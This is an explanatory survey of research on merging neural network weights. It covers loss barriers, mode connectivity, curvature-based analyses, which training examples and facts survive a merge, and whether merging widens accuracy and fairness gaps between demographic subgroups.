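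Reordering neurons can't fix every conflict. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that label a point positive if $x_1$ is below zero and $x_2$ is above zero. One network tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other tests them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but no reordering makes them safe to average. Averaging them without reordering cancels every weight that carries the input forward, and the remaining numbers give an output of −1 (negative) for every point. A quarter of the points are positive, so the merged network is 75% accurate but misses every positive one. Training may never produce such a pair, and Ainsworth and colleagues think ordinary training methods favour solutions that can be averaged.

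### Signals that fade from layer to layer

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, studied merged networks whose constituents started from different random weights. They split each layer's output into a part that depends on the input and a fixed offset, which is what the layer outputs when the input is all zeros. In merges of two eight-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, the input-dependent part shrank towards zero from layer to layer, while the offset grew until it dominated, so the merged network's output hardly depended on the image.

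The shrinking compounds across layers, just as dilution compounds across two consecutive weights. If merging multiplies the signal by a factor $c$ at each layer, $c^l$ of it remains after $l$ layers. With $c = 0.7$, less than 6% remains after eight layers. An offset that enters at the sixth layer passes through only two more, so 49% of it remains.

Qu and Horvath averaged the weights of two image networks that each had an accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The averaged network scored 10%, the same as guessing. Matching neurons by their activations raised this to 46.5%, and then rescaling each merged neuron's signal to its typical strength in the constituents raised it to 84.7%. When they kept the first eight of fourteen layers from both constituents and merged only the rest, accuracy reached 92.4%, slightly above either constituent, but this required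 20% more weights.

A fall from 92% to 10% is obvious, so it is not a hidden subgroup loss, but the repair could still leave one. It rescales each neuron by a single factor computed over the whole training distribution. If a neuron responds to both common and rare inputs and its signal weakens only on the rare ones, that factor will hardly change. Qu and Horvath report overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether this happens.

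They also found that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally improved merging in linear networks because early signals can bypass later layers. Large language models have these connections, and the constituents of a merged language model usually share a base model, so a complete collapse is less likely.

### Loss barriers between models

Researchers look for conflict by moving in small steps along the straight line from one model's weights to the other's and measuring the loss at each step. If the loss rises above the level that the two ends would lead one to expect, there is a loss barrier. Its height is

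$$\text{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the share of the first model. Two models with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected, and researchers often describe them as lying in the same basin of the loss surface. The uniform average of two models is the point at $\alpha = 0.5$, so a high barrier there means a bad merge.

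*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any section of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The barrier height between the ends is zero, because no point is above 0.50. But the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

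### Two reading strategies in BERT

Juneja and colleagues applied this measure to 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The models all started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

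A model can do well on MNLI with the shortcut of assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever they share most of their words, since it often does. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but it doesn't imply "The dog was scared by the cat", which shares just as many words. HANS is a diagnostic test made of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. Juneja and colleagues mainly used the pairs whose words overlap but whose first sentence doesn't imply the second.

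They used the ordinary MNLI validation loss to compute the convexity gap between models, then grouped the models by that gap. This gave two clusters, the smaller with 12 models.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS accuracy, overlapping words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The clusters differ by half a point on the ordinary test and by about 20 points on the diagnostic one. Neither does well on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%. Results in the larger cluster vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

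Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the larger one takes grammar into account. But using grammar brings its own shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any clause it contains. "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains "the dog barked" but doesn't imply it. The models that did well on HANS pairs of this type tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster. So each strategy fails on a different kind of unusual input, and a developer who picked a model by its MNLI score would hardly notice either failure.

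To compare the clusters, the researchers took the five best and five worst models on the overlapping-word test. The best models connected well with each other, and so did the worst, but barriers separated the two groups. Swapped neurons probably don't explain the barriers, since the neurons were already aligned according to the *Git Re-Basin* methods.

These barriers appeared in the ordinary MNLI loss, and MNLI accuracy fell where the barrier was high. The HANS loss had no corresponding peak. This is therefore not evidence of a hidden loss on unusual inputs, because anyone who averaged a model from each cluster would have noticed the damage on the standard test.

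In a second experiment, Juneja and colleagues searched for and found a bent path between two models from opposite clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The HANS loss, however, peaked partway along it. An ordinary merge wouldn't produce the models on this path, because they aren't averages of the two endpoints, but they show that loss can stay nearly constant on the standard test while becoming much higher on unusual inputs.

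The pattern may not hold widely. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the clusters' F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, differed by only about one point on the diagnostic test (0.436 against 0.424). RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its fine-tuned versions were about as high as BERT's. Training the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the barriers between BERT models. HANS is also a constructed test rather than a subgroup of MNLI's inputs, although some users may send a model many sentences like these.

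### Does a barrier mean that two models use different rules?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of when two models follow the same rule. It assumes that each input is generated from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A model is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute at random doesn't raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. A model that recognises cows by shape and one that recognises them by the grass around them are dissimilar, even if both correctly identify every cow in a field.

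To test this, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the correct class. They trained one network on pictures with boxes and another on pictures without. The first network learned to rely on the box and the second ignored it. Loss rose along the straight line between the two networks' weights, even after the researchers aligned the neurons, but it stayed low along a simple curved path.

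Based on such experiments and a proof for a simplified network with one hidden layer, they conjecture that two trained models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no reordering of their neurons makes them linearly connected. This agrees with the BERT results.

They also took a network trained on data where 60% of the pictures had a box and fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a low learning rate, which keeps the changes to the weights small, the fine-tuned network scored 75.8% on clean pictures but only 17.5% when they added a box in a random position. When they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it, 90.1% of the network's answers still matched the box. In related experiments, networks fine-tuned with low or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original. So two constituents may have no barrier between them because both still rely on the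 same bad shortcut from their base model.

Under the conjecture, a barrier also implies that two models use different rules, but models with different rules don't always have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues point to linear models as an exception. Suppose two features are always equal in ordinary data. Model A uses only the first, with weights (1, 0), and model B uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Their average has weights (0.5, 0.5) and gives the same output as both whenever the features are equal, so there is no barrier on ordinary data. On a rare input with features 1 and −1, A outputs 1 and B outputs −1, but the average outputs 0, which is wrong whichever model was right. Lubana and colleagues consider such exceptions mainly theoretical for networks trained in the usual way, and expect them only when the competing rules are about equally complex.

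### Models of one task trained on different domains

Constituents often learn the same task from different sources of data, such as patient scans from several hospitals, and each may perform well on one subgroup. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such models conflict more when merged than models of unrelated tasks do.

Their argument rests on the directions in which fine-tuning changes each layer. A layer's changes form a matrix $\Delta$, and a standard decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of it. To compare models $i$ and $j$, the researchers compute how much of $i$'s change lies within the main directions of $j$:

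$$\text{SAR}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_j\Delta_i\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

$\Pi_j$ keeps only the part along $j$'s main directions, and the double bars denote a matrix's overall size. The ratio is 1 if all of $i$'s change lies in those directions and 0 if none does. Chaves and colleagues compared image models fine-tuned on eight tasks, such as reading digits and classifying satellite images, with models fine-tuned on six domains of DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in different visual styles. The ratios were consistently higher between the DomainNet models.

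They interpret this overlap as conflict, but the ratio ignores signs, so it would also be high for two identical updates. It measures the opportunity for conflict, because updates that share a direction can cancel, compete or reinforce each other.

Their accuracy results leave this open too. On DomainNet, task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ scored 5.4%, far below the base model's 56.1%. Conflict could explain the drop, but so could agreement, because if five constituents make similar changes, adding all five at full size moves the weights up to five times too far.

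The proposed merging method, SCORE, expresses all the updates in one shared set of directions. It keeps each update's strength along those directions and removes unusually large interactions between different directions. With the smallest of the three image models tested, SCORE averaged 65.7% over eight datasets, compared with 64.6% for a prediction ensemble and 55.6% for the base model. Keeping all the interactions lowered the average to 7.6%.

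They measured accuracy on a domain that none of the constituents had trained on, and repeated this for every domain. This usefully tests how well a merged model performs on new data, but it can't show whether the merged model would be less accurate on a hospital's patients than that hospital's own constituent.

### When can a barrier stay hidden?

Whether a conflict appears in the overall loss depends on how many inputs it affects and on what the merge does to the rest. The excess loss of the average is its loss minus the mean of the two constituents' losses. As with accuracy, each subgroup contributes to the overall figure in proportion to its share of the inputs. Suppose the excess is 1.0 on a subgroup with 2% of the inputs. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, that is like the probability of the correct answer falling from 80% to about 29%, yet it adds only 0.02 to the overall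 loss. If averaging also lowers the loss on the other inputs by 0.03, as it easily might, the overall excess is 0.02 × 1.0 − 0.98 × 0.03, or about −0.01. The average's overall loss is then below the constituents' mean, so there is no barrier at the midpoint. The convexity gap can also miss the problem because it uses the same overall loss.

The BERT conflict was probably visible because both reading strategies affect how a model processes almost any pair of sentences, so mixing them also disrupted common inputs. The collapse in networks with different starting weights was visible because every input passes through the fading layers. A conflict is more likely to go unnoticed if the weights involved matter only for rare inputs, as in the dialect version of the two-neuron example, or if the conflicting rules give the same answer on all common inputs.

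Zaman and colleagues' experiments with planted shortcuts give some support for silent conflict. When they interpolated between the weights of two models with different marker rules, accuracy dropped even on marked sentences that both models got right. This drop would have shown up in a barrier measured on the marked sentences alone, but not in one measured on ordinary reviews.

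## Why are rare and difficult inputs lost first?

A merge makes the same change to the weights for every input, but rare and difficult inputs tend to be more sensitive to that change. The theory applies directly to subgroups. Most of the experiments, however, study difficult training examples, single facts or whole tasks, and their results only partly agree on what makes a skill fragile.

### The slope and curvature of a group's loss

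Take one constituent and let $d$ be its displacement, the merged model's weights minus its own. Let $L_g$ be the average loss on subgroup $g$. For a small displacement, a second-order Taylor expansion (a standard approximation from calculus) gives the change in that loss:

$$\Delta L_g \approx \nabla L_g^{\top} d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H_g\, d$$

The gradient $\nabla L_g$ is the slope of the group's loss at the constituent's weights. The Hessian $H_g$ is a matrix that describes the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. All subgroups share the same $d$, but each has its own gradient and curvature.

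Suppose a merge moves the weights by a distance of 0.2 from a point where the loss gradient is zero for both a common group and a rare group. If the common group's loss has a curvature of 2 in the direction of the move, that loss rises by ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04. If the rare group's loss has a curvature of 40, that loss rises by 0.8. If the correct answer to an input had a probability of 80%, the first rise would lower it to about 77% and the second to about 36%.

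Training ends near a point where the overall gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual groups are often not zero. They only need to cancel out when weighted by group size. If 2% of the training data belongs to a rare group, its gradient must be 49 times as long as the gradient of the other 98% and point the opposite way. Suppose the rare group's gradient has length 1 and the merge moves the weights 0.2 along it. The rare group's loss then rises by 0.2 and the loss on everything else falls by about 0.004, so the overall loss doesn't change. A move in the opposite direction would help the rare group just as much, so a large gradient makes the result for that group less predictable, but not necessarily worse.

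*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same expansion to study pruning, which shrinks a network by removing its least important weights. The paper states that smaller groups have larger gradients once training has converged. With two groups, this follows from the cancelling described above. With more groups, it is only a tendency, because a small group's gradient could be zero while the larger groups' gradients cancel.

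They also derive an upper bound on a group's curvature for classifiers with two classes. One part of the bound contains the factor $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 when $f$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $f$ is 0.99, so inputs near the decision boundary can have much higher curvature. Another part grows with the model's error. A model trained on few examples from a group is more likely to misclassify the group's inputs or give them probabilities near 0.5, so both parts allow higher curvature for rare groups, though an upper bound doesn't guarantee it.

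Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a network that classified people by ethnicity. The largest group, White, made up 42% of the data, and a group labelled Others made up 7%. As they pruned more weights, accuracy on the largest group held steady and eventually rose, while accuracy on Others, which started lower, dropped sharply. Pruning moves the weights in different directions than merging does, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to merges.

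The expansion can also underestimate the damage, because it is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a two-class model scores the correct answer 5 points above the wrong one, which gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%. The loss is almost flat there. If a merge lowers the difference to −1, the loss rises by 1.31, but the expansion predicts a rise of only 0.16. A constituent that has memorised a rare example with high confidence may therefore seem insensitive on that example, even though the merged model gets it wrong.

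### Distance and sensitivity in theories of merging

*FairMerging*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a sensitivity analysis to derive an upper bound on the fairness gap, the disparity between subgroups that merging causes. The bound has a merging-magnitude term, which measures how far the merged weights are from a target model's, and sensitivity terms, which determine how unevenly this difference affects the subgroups' losses.

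In the earlier example, the losses rose by 0.04 and 0.8, a gap of 0.76. Halving the distance to 0.1 would reduce the gap to 0.19, as would dividing both curvatures by four. The proposed method addresses both terms by first making the target model less sensitive and then choosing the merging coefficients with fairness in mind. But the bound only limits how large the gap can get, so it takes experiments to show whether merging widens gaps between groups.

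Similar results exist for whole tasks. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) studies differentially private models, whose training limits what they can reveal about any one person's data. It proves a bound on the average loss from merging that shrinks if either the curvature or the displacement is small. A training method designed to reduce both raised the average accuracy of merged image models over eight tasks by 3.9 to 4.6 points, depending on the merging method. These gains don't show which quantity matters more, because the training method targeted both.

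If curvature matters, a merge should stay closer to the constituents with high curvature. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) derives that the best merge under the second-order approximation is an average weighted by curvature. Suppose two constituents differ by 0.4 in a single weight, and their losses have curvatures of 2 and 40. Uniform averaging puts the merged weight halfway between them, and the losses rise by 0.04 and 0.8. The curvature-weighted average is 0.38 from the first and 0.02 from the second, so the losses rise by about 0.15 and 0.01.

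This protects a sensitive skill that makes up a constituent's whole task, but not one that belongs to a small subgroup of the task's inputs. If 2% of a constituent's inputs have a curvature of 40 and the rest have a curvature of 2, its overall curvature is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 40, or 2.76. When this constituent is merged with one whose curvature is 2, it gets only 58% of the weight, and the subgroup's loss still rises by about 0.56.

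In practice, accounting for curvature has helped only a little. Lu and colleagues merged image models for eight tasks, and their curvature-weighted method averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a similar method that ignores curvature. On the worst task, the two methods scored 66.5% and 65.7%. On the largest of their three networks, the average gain was only 0.06 points. A crude estimate of curvature can be worse than none. An older method that estimates curvature separately for each weight scored 53.9% on the smallest network, compared with 65.3% for uniform averaging.

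### Gradient mismatch

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, arrive at distance and curvature by comparing the merge with joint fine-tuning. In their simplest case, two constituents each minimise their own loss $\ell_t$ plus a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero, so $\theta_1 = -\nabla\ell_1(\theta_1)$ and $\theta_2 = -\nabla\ell_2(\theta_2)$. A model trained jointly, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ on the two losses, satisfies

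$$\theta_{1+2} = -\alpha_1\nabla\ell_1(\theta_{1+2}) - \alpha_2\nabla\ell_2(\theta_{1+2})$$

Subtracting the weighted average of the constituents gives the merged model's error in weight space:

$$\theta_{1+2} - (\alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2) = -\sum_{t=1}^{2}\alpha_t\big[\nabla\ell_t(\theta_{1+2}) - \nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the gradient mismatch, the difference between the slope of a constituent's loss at the joint model's weights and its slope at the constituent's own weights. A Taylor approximation turns it into $H_t(\theta_{1+2}-\theta_t)$, which is curvature times distance. Uniform averaging and task arithmetic in effect treat $H_t$ as zero, so they leave the mismatch uncorrected. When Daheim and colleagues added datasets to a language model trained on film reviews, reducing the mismatch reduced the test error.

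They estimate the resulting difference in any test loss by multiplying the error in the weights by that loss's gradient. The same estimate works for a single subgroup. The error in the weights is the same for all subgroups, so those whose loss rises most steeply in that direction are hurt most. But the comparison is with a jointly trained model, which may do worse on a subgroup than the best constituent. A small mismatch therefore doesn't rule out the merged model doing worse on that subgroup than the best constituent.

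### Which training examples do merged models forget?

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, looked at individual examples. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP ViT-B-32, a pretrained image network, on eight classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. They rated the difficulty of each training example $x$ by its EL2N score:

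$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y\rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of predicted class probabilities, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score is about 0.14 if a model gives the correct class 90% and one other class 10%, and about 1.13 if it gives them 20% and 80%. The researchers computed the scores after only 32 training steps, averaged them over ten runs separate from the models they merged, and sorted the examples into ten equal bins.

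They counted an example as forgotten if the constituent classified it correctly and the merged model did not, also called a negative flip. For all three merging methods they examined, over half of the forgotten examples were among the hardest 30%. If difficulty made no difference, the share would be about 30%. A hard example was therefore at least 2.3 times as likely to be forgotten as one of the easier 70%. Nearly half of the forgotten examples could still come from the easier 70%, so difficulty is far from a complete explanation.

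Models learn hard examples late. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of examples accounted for more than half of the training loss. Between steps 256 and 2,048, accuracy on that tenth rose from 75.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy on the easiest tenth was 100% at both steps.

To test whether the models were memorising these examples, Horoi and colleagues trained 40 models on each dataset, leaving out a random selection of easy, medium and hard examples each time. They compared confidence in the correct answer between models that had trained on an example and models that had not. The difference never exceeded 0.01 for easy examples and stayed around 0.05 for medium ones, but for hard examples it rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. Even a model trained on nearly all of the same dataset often hasn't learned the hard examples left out of its training, so constituents trained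 on other tasks are unlikely to have learned them. Averaging should therefore dilute what one constituent has memorised, as it diluted the planted shortcuts.

Horoi and colleagues instead blame conflicts between the constituents' updates, which they think become more idiosyncratic as training continues. Their evidence is weak. The share of weights with opposing signs in a pair of constituents rose only from 7.2% to 8.0% between steps 4 and 2,048. A measure they call variance grew much more, by a factor of 6.4 between steps 256 and 2,048 alone. But this measure is the average squared size of the weight changes, so it grows whenever constituents move further from the base model, whether or not they conflict. Its growth means that the changes became about 2.5 times as large. That greater distance from the base model could by itself explain why longer training also made most merges worse.

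All of this concerns training examples, and forgetting a memorized example may not affect a model's answers to new inputs. Some of the hardest examples probably have wrong labels too, and a merged model that stops reproducing a wrong label has improved. But mislabelling can't be the whole explanation, because the hard examples must have taught the models something useful. Merged models did worse on test data when their constituents had trained without the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of examples than when the constituents had trained on everything.

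These results are averages over whole tasks, so they don't show which test inputs benefited. Difficulty is also different from rarity, since a blurred digit is hard to read although digits are common, and a rare traffic sign may be easy to recognise. Horoi and colleagues did not check whether particular kinds of image were overrepresented among the forgotten examples.

### Which facts survive a merge?

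Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, studied why some updates survive merging better than others. They give each update a mergeability score, its average performance over $N$ merges with randomly chosen partners:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(\theta_0 + \tau^{(i)}\big)$$

$\tau^{(i)}$ is the merged update in trial $i$, and $f$ measures performance on whatever the original update was meant to teach.

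In their main experiment, each update taught a language model one fact. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, with eight answer choices per question. The model answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text about the entity, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each adapter with 50 others, five or ten times, using KNOTS, a method that aligns LoRA updates before combining them. Each fact's score is the share of these merges in which the model still answered the question correctly. The scores did not match what chance would produce if every fact were equally likely to survive.

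The base model's prior knowledge best predicted which facts survived. Before training, the model gave some wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, and this gap was smaller for facts that survived more often. The surviving facts also gained more probability during training. Both findings fit the linear scorer, where a skill survives if its diluted signal $r/K$ exceeds the opposing term $b$. The initial gap corresponds to $b$ and the gain during training to $r$.

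Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole tasks. They took 81 adapters from a public collection, each at least 99% accurate on its own language task, and merged each with ten others. Tasks on which the base model was already more accurate had higher mergeability scores. But the score is the merged model's accuracy, not the share of the gain it retained, which weakens this evidence because the correlation would appear even if every task retained the same share. For example, if two tasks started at 70% and 10%, both reached 99% before merging, and each kept half of its gain, they would end at about 85% and 55%. The single-fact experiment doesn't have this problem, since the base model had answered all of those questions wrongly.

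The link with prior knowledge also depends on the merging method. It held with TIES but disappeared when they averaged the adapters of a second language model, Qwen-2.5-3B. They suggest that too few facts had intermediate scores, because under plain averaging a fact usually survived either every merge or none. When they fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights instead of using adapters, the link generally reappeared, even under plain averaging. Averaging also left more facts intact in every merge than TIES or KNOTS did, so resolving conflicts may remove some facts that would otherwise survive.

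### Difficulty or prior knowledge?

Horoi and colleagues connect forgetting to difficult examples, but Rahamim and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training data hardly predicted which facts survived. They measured difficulty by the length of the training text and by its perplexity, which is higher when the base model predicts the text less well. The facts that survived every merge had the highest average perplexity, 10.4 compared with 9.3 to 9.8 for the rest. But the training texts were general passages about an entity, and much of their content was unrelated to the question. For the 81 tasks, where the training examples had the same form as the test, lower perplexity went with higher mergeability.

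The two studies use different terms, but in both, the inputs that the base model was furthest from getting right were the most likely to be lost. CLIP has probably changed little after 32 training steps, so the examples with high EL2N scores are largely those that the pretrained network can't yet classify.

The two explanations still differ in whether they attribute the fragility to the example or to the base model. Horoi and colleagues treat difficulty as an intrinsic property of the data, whereas prior knowledge depends on the base model's pretraining. A dialect isn't inherently harder than the standard language, but the pretraining data may contain very little of it. Repeating the forgetting experiment with two base models pretrained on different data would help distinguish the explanations. If both merges forgot the same examples, intrinsic difficulty would be the better explanation.

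### Does the length of an update matter?

In the single-fact experiment, the length (norm) of an update had a correlation of only 0.10 with its mergeability score. The sensitivity argument suggests that longer updates should be more fragile, because a longer update usually puts a constituent farther from the merged model. The adapters all had the same size and training settings, so their updates may not have varied enough in length to show this effect. A longer update may also carry a stronger signal, which would help it survive merging.

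There was no steady trend among the 81 tasks either, but the updates with the lowest scores were unusually long. Their average norm was 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports a clearer effect for vision tasks whose updates differ widely in length. Merging worked best for the two tasks with the smallest and most similar updates, and considerably worse when some updates were much larger than others. But rescaling all the updates to the same length did not work well. Length may partly reflect something else, such as how much a task requires the base model to change.

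### Does survival depend on the other constituents?

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself. When they combined facts that had survived every merge with different groups of more fragile facts, the robust facts survived about equally well in each group. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) instead attributes success to properties of pairs of models, such as the distance between their gradients and how far their updates overlap. The partner also mattered for the planted shortcuts in BERT, which survived much better if both constituents had learned them.

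The number of constituents may explain much of this disagreement. In a uniform average of $K$ models, the displacement of constituent $t$ is

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s\neq t}\tau_s - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau_t$$

The first term comes from the other constituents and the second from the constituent's own update. Suppose all the updates have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. In a merge of two, both terms have length 0.5, so the other constituent matters as much as the constituent's own update. In a merge of 51, the constituent's own term has length 0.98, while the other 50 updates mostly cancel out and leave a term of length 0.14, so changing the other constituents makes little difference.

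The single-fact experiment used merges of 51 adapters. KNOTS isn't uniform averaging, but other results from the same study fit this explanation. When Rahamim and colleagues merged only a handful of adapters, those with higher mergeability scores no longer did consistently better. Their test of different partners also used only the most robust facts, which could best withstand a bad partner. These facts were unrelated, so the partners had little in common. A rare skill with a small margin may depend much more on its partners, especially in a merge of two or three models.

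## Does merging widen gaps between groups of people?

Merging sometimes widens gaps between groups of people and sometimes narrows them, and few researchers have measured the effect directly. According to *FairMerging*, a merge may increase the disparity between subgroups while average accuracy stays competitive. In experiments across several datasets, networks and merging methods, its proposed method reduced the disparities, which implies that some remained after ordinary merges. Other researchers have merged models for hate speech, face photographs and speech recognition. Some found no consistent harm, and others found gains in every demographic category. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared merged models with different baselines, and because some measured each group's accuracy while others measured the difference between groups.

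### One merged model, several baselines

Suppose two constituents learn the same task, one from a larger group's data and one from a smaller group's data. The table gives invented accuracies in percent.

| Model | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 50 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 88 | 74 |
| Constituent for the larger group | 90 | 60 |
| Constituent for the smaller group | 76 | 82 |
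| Merged model | 86 | 72 |

Whether merging widens the gap between the groups depends on the baseline. Compared with the base model, the merged model is better for both groups and narrows the gap from 20 points to 14. Compared with joint fine-tuning, both groups lose 2 points and the gap stays at 14. But if each group was already using its own constituent, the larger group loses 4 points and the smaller group loses 10, so the gap grows from 8 points to 14.

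A gap can also close because the merged model performs worse for both groups. If it scored 60% for each, the gap would be zero, but both groups would be worse off than with joint fine-tuning or their own constituents.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Research on group fairness often uses classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to flag a comment as hate speech. Two measures are common. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the difference between two groups, $a$ and $b$, in how often the classifier says yes:

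$$\text{DPD} = \big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid a) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid b)\big|$$

The equalized odds difference (EOD) takes the correct answers into account. It compares the groups' true positive rates (the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags) and their false positive rates (the share of harmless comments that it flags), and takes the larger difference:

$$\text{EOD} = \max\big\{\,|\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b|,\; |\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b|\,\big\}$$

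Suppose there are 100 comments for each group, 40 of them hateful in group $a$ and 20 in group $b$. The classifier flags 36 hateful and 6 harmless comments in group $a$, and 14 hateful and 8 harmless ones in group $b$. It flags 42% of group $a$'s comments and 22% of group $b$'s, so the DPD is 0.20. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, and the false positive rates are both 10%, so the EOD is also 0.20.

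A perfect classifier would have an EOD of zero but a DPD of 0.20, because one group has more hateful comments. A classifier that flags nothing would score zero on both measures and look perfectly fair, so neither measure means much without the classifier's accuracy.

### Hate speech, toxic comments and faces

In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate model on each demographic group's data and merged these constituents by task arithmetic, with the same $\lambda$ for every group. They compared the merged model with two models trained on all groups' pooled data, one by fine-tuning every weight and the other with LoRA. They did not compare it with the constituents, so we can't tell from the results whether a group would have been better off with its own model.

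Their main experiment used the language model LLaMA2-7B and 6,898 short texts from the Berkeley D-Lab hate speech dataset. The gender part has seven groups. Women have 2,057 texts and men have 817, but trans women have only 148, non-binary people 114 and "other" 59. The race part has eight groups, ranging from 1,007 texts for Black people to 153 for Native Americans and 138 for Pacific Islanders. These counts cover the whole dataset, so the test groups are smaller. Even if all 59 texts in the smallest group were used for testing, an accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

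The researchers also merged two smaller language models, DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for detecting toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset. For images, they used a vision network that predicted whether people in the UTKFace photographs were over 30. Tran and colleagues tested pruning on the same photographs. The table compares the merged models with full fine-tuning on the pooled data ("joint"). It gives 95% confidence intervals, except where the paper reports only a single figure. The DPD and EOD are worst-case values across the groups.

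| Experiment | Accuracy (%), joint | Accuracy (%), merged | DPD, joint | DPD, merged | EOD, joint | EOD, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, gender | 79.1–84.9 | 80.3–88.2 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.00–0.18 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Hate speech, race | 79.0–90.4 | 79.7–87.2 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Toxicity, gender (DistilBERT) | 94.6–94.8 | 94.0 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.05 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.34 |
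| Toxicity, race (DistilBERT) | 94.7 | 93.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.13 |
| Toxicity, gender (Qwen) | 88.4–88.6 | 81.0–82.0 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Age from faces, race | 84.6–86.0 | 72.3–73.8 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.18–0.27 | 0.17–0.23 |
| Age from faces, gender | 84.7–86.0 | 72.3–73.8 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.09–0.14 |

On hate speech, the intervals for the joint and merged models overlap on every measure. The merged model was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight race groups. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that merging does not systematically harm subgroup fairness compared with either baseline. That is a reasonable summary of the results, but the groups are so small that the study could easily miss a real loss in one of them.

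The DistilBERT results favour merging most clearly. The gaps fall by roughly 40% to 60%, while accuracy drops by about a point or less. But an EOD can fall from 0.63 to 0.34 either because the model catches more toxic comments in the worst-served group or because it catches fewer in the best-served one. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so a model can miss many more toxic ones without losing much overall accuracy. Comparing each group's true positive rate before and after merging would show which happened.

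The Qwen merge had about twice the EOD of full fine-tuning and was about 7 points less accurate. It did better than the LoRA model, whose accuracy was 77% to 79% and whose EOD was between 0.23 and 0.36. Whether the merge looks fair therefore depends on which of these two jointly trained models it is compared with.

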